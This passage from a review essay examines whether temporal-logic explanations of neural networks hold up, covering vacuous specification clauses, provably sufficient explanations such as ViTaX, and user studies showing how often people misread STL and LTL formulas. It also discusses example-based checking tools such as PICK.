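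The altered signals have to be realistic, because a network may behave oddly on inputs that could never occur. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) addresses this for traces of events by expressing background knowledge as a temporal formula and searching only among altered traces that satisfy it. For the car, such a formula could rule out gaps that jump by 10 metres in a second.

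When a network is trained to satisfy a specification, a related question is whether the specification influenced what it learned. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent must cross a frozen lake, reach a goal and avoid holes. A further clause requires the agent to visit a square called "reset" after any visit to one called "act". One eight-move path visits both squares, and another eight-move path avoids "act". Both satisfy the specification and earn the same reward, but the second path meets the reset clause only because it never visits "act".

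Bacchiani detects this by treating "reset" as impossible in the formula, which reduces the clause to "never visit act". A run that still satisfies this stricter formula never triggered the clause. The vacuity score is the share of successful runs that satisfy the stricter formula, so if 80 out of 100 successful runs avoid "act", the score is 0.8. Bacchiani also computes the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy could achieve. If that is 0 and the trained policy scores 1, the policy satisfies the clause only by never visiting "act", even though the lake allows successful runs that visit it.

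Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the results can fail to show whether the clause influenced training. When the reward depends only on satisfying the formula, the path that avoids "act" earns the full reward with or without the reset clause, so any difference between the two trained policies may come from how the learning algorithm breaks ties. Bacchiani also found related problems in a collection of 173 published specifications, and showed that an experiment with two truly different objectives does detect an effect. Anyone who argues that a specification loss made a controller safe needs evidence of this kind, because the satisfaction rate can be high even if a clause had no effect on training.

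### Explanations with a proof

A set of inputs is a provably sufficient explanation if fixing their values keeps the network's decision the same however the other inputs vary within a stated range. Verification tools prove this for all the infinitely many variations in that range, whereas changing signals one at a time tests only a sample of them.

This gives a direct way to compare a formula with a network. If the gaps are 12, 9, 6, 8 and 7 metres, and each reading can vary by up to 2 metres, only the 6 at second 2 could fall below 5. Holding that reading fixed is therefore enough to keep the car's rule satisfied. A verifier can then try to prove that this also keeps the network's answer at "safe". If it finds a counterexample, the network's answer depends on other readings.

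According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), finding the smallest sufficient set can in general require a number of proofs that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and each proof is an NP-hard problem. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation by building a much smaller network. Any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original, so they run the proofs on the smaller one and enlarge it only where necessary.

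Another approach is to use a network that is easier to explain. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results. Suppose the score for "safe" leads by 5 points, and changes to four inputs could reduce the lead by at most 4, 3, 1 and 1. Fixing the input worth 4 still leaves a possible loss of 5, enough to eliminate the lead. Fixing the inputs worth 4 and 3 leaves a possible loss of only 2, so we can identify these two as a smallest sufficient set without a search. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* reports smaller explanations and much shorter computing times than earlier methods.

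Temporal rules do not fit this design well. "Always" depends on the lowest reading, so the effect of one reading depends on all the others, which a sum of separate effects cannot express. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) studies additive models that allow inputs to interact. It notes that for general networks, the exact problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder than NP.

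Safety engineers may care more about one particular mistake than about all possible ones. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give the example of a network mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign. Their method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for "60". It then searches for the largest number of pixels, counted from the top of the ranking, that can all change by a set amount without "60" scoring higher than "stop". The search halves the range each time, so an image of 784 pixels needs only about ten proofs. The result is a statement of the form "even if these pixels change this much, the network will not score 60 higher than stop".

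On handwritten digits, ViTaX took 12 seconds per image on average and returned 121 pixels. VeriX, an earlier method that guards against every alternative class, took 700 seconds and returned 472. On traffic signs, ViTaX took 47 seconds and returned 31 pixels, while VeriX took 1,536 seconds and returned 765. ViTaX was much faster, but the pixel counts are not comparable, because VeriX returns pixels that are enough to keep the decision the same, whereas ViTaX returns pixels that may safely change. A short list from ViTaX can therefore mean that the network is fragile.

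Wang and colleagues also report much higher fidelity for ViTaX, 0.56 against 0.16 on digits and 0.78 against 0.10 on signs. Their fidelity score measures how far changing the selected pixels pushes the network towards the dangerous class, not agreement with the network, and ViTaX selects pixels for exactly that property. Unlike STELLE's separability scores, the proof is about the network. But it covers one image at a time, and a list of pixels doesn't describe a pattern over time. The published tests are on images and on a task that predicts an aircraft's position, not on temporal formulas.

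### Exact formulas over obscure predicates

A formula that describes the computation perfectly may still explain little if nobody understands its predicates. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) raises this objection to rules extracted from trained networks. Rules that mimic a network's behaviour may use variables that mean nothing to people, or work by a different mechanism from the network's.

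This problem is more serious for some predicates than for others. STELLE rescales every measurement before training, so "x₁ ≥ 1.84" means at least 1.84 standard deviations above average. An engineer who has the average and the standard deviation can convert that back into ordinary units. Nobody can do the same for a predicate like "embedding distance at most 0.409", which Embedding Temporal Logic uses. A reasoning shortcut is worse than either, because a reader has no reason to suspect that a symbol called "pedestrian" actually detects cyclists.

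When the detectors are simple, an exact formula narrows the problem, because engineers then need to test only the detectors. But in a monitor for "never a hazard", almost all of the computation happens inside the network that recognises hazards. The formula accounts for only the last step, so it does not fully explain what the monitor did.

The list of predicates may also contain none that describes what is happening in a signal. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) proposes a score to detect this. The method divides a signal into segments, measures how far each one is from the nearest known concept, and converts the average distance into a number between 0 and 1. A classifier's confidence cannot serve this purpose, because normalisation removes the distances before the classifier receives the concepts.

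However, the score uses the average distance, which can hide a segment that no concept covers. A signal whose 20 segments all lie at the typical distance scores 0.37. A signal with 19 segments at half the typical distance and one at five times the typical distance scores 0.48, so it appears better described. For a safety monitor, the largest distance would be a better warning than the average.

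## Can people use the formula?

Before relying on a formula, people need to validate it, which means checking that it permits only the behaviour they want. Researchers often call temporal logic readable because every symbol in a formula has a defined meaning. "Always in [0,4], distance at least 5" specifies a quantity, a limit and a period, whereas a single weight in a neural network means nothing by itself. But a person can understand every symbol and still not see which behaviours the whole formula permits.

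Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence that people can understand formal specifications. They searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with words such as "interpretable", and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited relevant social science research. None of the 25 had anyone other than its authors interpret a formula. One search can miss papers, but Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, list six papers with the same gap, including the one on NN-TLI.

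### Does every permitted path win?

Siu and colleagues tested whether 62 adults could check STL specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a specification of blue's movements. They could answer that the specification was valid, meaning every path that satisfied it would win, that no path could satisfy it, or that some path could satisfy it and lose. Each person judged 30 cases, with the specification shown as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

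Participants' average accuracy was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Siu and colleagues detected no effect of the format or of the formula's complexity. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

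Participants tended to err in the dangerous direction: they often failed to notice that a specification allowed blue to lose. They were right about more than half of the valid specifications but averaged only 45 percent overall, so they were right about fewer than roughly 40 percent of the invalid ones.

In a simplified example, the goal is at square (8,8), a red player stands at (5,5), and blue loses by coming within one square of red. The specification is "eventually in [0,30], at (8,8), and always in [0,30], not at (5,5)". A path around the edge of the grid satisfies it and wins, but a path through (4,5) also satisfies it and loses. A reader who pictures only the first path will call the specification valid. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants did something like this.

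TLINet's formula for the robot arm, which never mentioned block B, had the same kind of flaw.

### Working through examples by hand

Hurley and colleagues tested whether people do better when they have to construct examples. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game, in which blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications, with the operators written as words, and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

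A control group answered without drawing anything. The other groups first had to draw paths on the grid. They drew three paths that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a runtime monitor rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
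| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With about 15 people per group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 5 or 10 points. But the results make a large benefit from one session of drawing unlikely.

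Accuracy rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 65 percent in 2024, but this is not evidence that people improved, because the two experiments differed. Random guessing would score 33 percent in 2023, when there were three possible answers, and 50 percent in 2024, when there were two. Participants who saw that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit in 2023, though they would have been marked correct in 2024. The games also differed, and the 2024 specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols compared with 17 to 49. Even the 2024 result falls within the 60 to 70 percent range that Hurley and colleagues consider unacceptable for most practical uses of automation.

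The drawings help explain why the extra work helped so little. Without feedback, 34 percent of the paths broke the specification participants had been told to follow. But understanding the specification was not enough either. When a specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They could find three winning paths, but this does not prove that every path wins. One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot is trying to get caught and check whether the specification stops it.

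### Misreading a short formula

People also misread formulas much shorter than these. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students taking a logic course and 29 researchers with experience of LTL. Most questions concerned a panel with red, green and blue lights. When translating formulas into English, students got 23 to 24 percent of answers wrong and researchers got 15 percent wrong. Both groups made more errors when translating English into formulas, where students got 47 percent wrong and researchers got 28 percent wrong.

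One question asked for the meaning of

(red until blue) and always red

The first part requires the blue light to come on at some step, with the red light on at every step before that. The second part requires the red light to be on at every step. The formula therefore means "red is always on, and blue comes on at least once".

Suppose red stays on forever and blue never comes on. A reader who translates the formula as "red is always on" will accept this trace, but the trace violates the formula because "until" requires its second condition to happen eventually. About half of the students in one round of the study treated the second condition as optional, as did 9 of 11 students in a later round and two of the researchers.

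If blue comes on at the third step while red stays on, the trace satisfies the formula. A reader who thinks that red must go off when blue comes on will reject this trace and conclude that no trace can satisfy the formula. Some participants also made this mistake.

Either misreading could cause problems in a monitor. An engineer might write "pump off until the operator confirms" to mean that the pump may not start without confirmation. In LTLf, the formula also requires the operator to confirm before the recording ends. A monitor would therefore report a violation after a night in which the pump stayed off and nobody needed to confirm anything.

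A later study covers both LTL and LTLf. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, compared several tasks. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for three of their groups:

| Group | Judging whether a trace satisfies a formula | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on an LTLf course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
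| Symposium on LTLf, mostly researchers | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners taught only by a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, and the symposium attendees were asked to finish in 15 minutes, so the rows are not directly comparable. In every row, though, judging one trace was the easiest task and writing a formula was the hardest.

### What defenders of readable formulas can reply

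In the capture-the-flag experiments, people had to consider every path that a specification permits, which Hurley and colleagues accept is unusually demanding. Finding out why one alarm went off is easier. If a monitor reports that the distances 12, 9, 6, 4 and 7 metres violate "always at least 5", the engineer only has to find the 4-metre reading.

The LTLf study contains a close test of this reply. Participants saw a formula and a trace that violated it, and had to explain the mismatch. In 2024, students answered in their own words, and only 4 of 90 explanations were wrong. Earlier groups had to choose from a list of explanations that sometimes overlapped, and their error rates were 20 and 22 percent. Greenman and colleagues attribute most of those errors to the list. These results support the defenders, but they come from trained readers, short traces and lights that are either on or off.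 They don't show how well an operator would explain an alarm from a learned STL formula with several time intervals.

Another reply is that learned formulas can be shorter than the ones in the experiments. TLINet needed only two conditions to classify ships. But neither STL experiment detected an effect of complexity. Siu and colleagues did see a slight trend towards more errors on complex specifications, and they suspect that stronger factors hid the effect. Neither experiment used learned formulas, so this reply is largely untested.

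Researchers have instead measured length or asked people what they prefer. Ferfoglia and colleagues count the symbols and variables in STELLE's explanations as a measure of readability. *RESTL* (2025), which describes a system that translates English into STL, reports that annotators preferred its more concise formulas. Preference is a poor guide to understanding, since participants in the 2023 experiment preferred the English text to the other formats but were no more accurate with it.

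Shortening a formula can even make validation harder, because readers cannot see a condition that training has removed.

Computers apply a formula correctly even when people misread it, so a monitor or verifier is useful even to someone who could not evaluate the formula by hand. But if the formula is wrong, the software will enforce the wrong rule. Greenman and colleagues (2022) add that a verifier finds no counterexample when the system and the formula contain the same mistake.

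A computer could have answered every question in the capture-the-flag experiments, because "blue wins" is easy to formalise. Hurley and colleagues chose such a simple goal so that they could score the answers. For a goal like "watch out for nearby cyclists", there may be no formula to compare the specification with, so a person has to judge whether the specification captures the goal.

### Asking people to judge examples

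Since people judge single traces more reliably than formulas, software can ask them about traces. PICK, which Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, does this for formulas that a language model has written:

1. The user describes the rule in English, and the language model writes several candidate formulas, typically about four.
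2. PICK looks for traces that some candidates accept and others reject.
3. The user sees two traces at a time and accepts or rejects each one, or marks it as unsure.
4. PICK drops a candidate once it has disagreed with the user twice. The process normally ends when one candidate has enough support or none is left.

Take the rule "the red light is on in exactly one state". In the 2022 study, four answers from researchers contained the same mistake, including this one:

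eventually (red and next always not red)

A correct version is

(not red) until (red and next always not red)

The two formulas disagree on a trace in which red is off, on, off, on and then off for good. The first accepts it because red is on at the fourth step and never again. The second rejects it because red was already on at the second step. A user who knows no logic can see that the light came on twice and reject the trace, which is evidence that the first formula is faulty.

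Prasad and colleagues first tested PICK on regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. One group of 50 people chose from a list of candidate expressions. Two more groups of 50 judged examples, either with the expressions visible or without them. The table gives the percentage who reached the right result:

| Pattern | Chose an expression | Judged examples, expressions visible | Judged examples, expressions hidden |
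|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates, with no correct candidate | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Judging examples helped a great deal with the first and third patterns. For times, the improvement was statistically significant only when the expressions were hidden, and for variable names there was no significant difference. The result for dates is less impressive than it looks, because the right answer was to eliminate every candidate, and a participant who judged examples carelessly could do that by accident.

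*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices using PICK matched people trained in LTL. The novices had essentially no knowledge of LTL and only classified traces. They needed a median of 8 classifications to choose among three candidate formulas and 13 to choose among nine. The comparison with trained people is inexact because participants in the earlier LTL studies wrote formulas, while PICK's users selected from existing ones. The result is still the most encouraging evidence from human participants in this area.

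PICK may succeed where drawing paths did not because the software chooses the examples. People who draw their own tend to draw what they expect, whereas PICK selects cases on which plausible formulas disagree. No experiment has compared the two directly. PICK also depends on its candidate formulas. If every candidate for the robot arm omitted block B, the examples that distinguish them might never show block B left on the table.

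One remedy is to consider far more formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a system that keeps up to 5.1 million LTLf formulas as candidates. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The system asks the user about the trace "pick up, pick up, deliver", and the user rejects it, which eliminates a formula that only required some delivery after every pickup. Over 36 target formulas, the system needed about 16 labelled traces on average, including the ten it started with.

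But a program that never made mistakes stood in for the user. The system discards every formula that disagrees with a label, so a single wrong label permanently removes the correct formula. If a person had an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging each trace, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 labels would be 56 percent. PICK's rule of two disagreements gives some protection. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that labelled examples are often error-prone and proposes multiple-choice questions about a program's behaviour instead.

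Hurley and colleagues suggest using robustness to choose examples for STL. A computer could generate varied paths that only just satisfy a specification, such as a drive in which the gap falls to 5.1 metres or a robot that passes right beside an obstacle. In these cases, a specification is most likely to permit something its author did not want. The idea could help engineers check a single learned formula because it doesn't need a second one, but Hurley and colleagues have not tested it on people.

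### Plain language, timelines and training

Translating a formula into English had no measurable benefit in the 2023 experiment, though it seems the obvious aid. Hurley and colleagues left out full translations because experiments in the 1990s by Rick Vinter and others had found that specifications in ordinary language encouraged readers to rely on everyday reasoning where they needed logic.

If a translation simply replaces the symbol U with "until", the reader has to guess which sense of the word applies. *Eventually, Understanding*, by Prasad and colleagues, compares "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" with "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full". Most people would take the first sentence to mean that the motor stops on arrival, but the second does not mean that the robot leaves the moment it is charged.

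Language models can write fuller explanations. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements five times each and explain how phrases in the requirement correspond to parts of the formula. They assessed the 450 formulas by hand, which measures how well the models translate but doesn't show whether non-experts understand the explanations. A fluent explanation could also describe the intended rule even when the formula expresses a different one.

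Newcomb and Ochoa also discuss ltl2timeline, a program that draws an LTL formula as a timeline. The drawing could make it obvious that "until" requires a second event, but they report no test with readers. In the LTLf study, Greenman and colleagues considered giving beginners a link to another LTL visualiser but decided against it because nobody had validated the tool and it might have introduced new misunderstandings.

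Training is the remaining option. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues built a tutor that adapts to each learner's misconceptions (*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, 2025). For example, if a student's answers suggest they believe a red light must go off when a blue light comes on, the tutor can explain the mistake and show a trace in which both stay on. This should help people read formulas, but finding a behaviour that a formula wrongly permits is a different skill. Hurley and colleagues propose testing people who already practise that skill at work, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.
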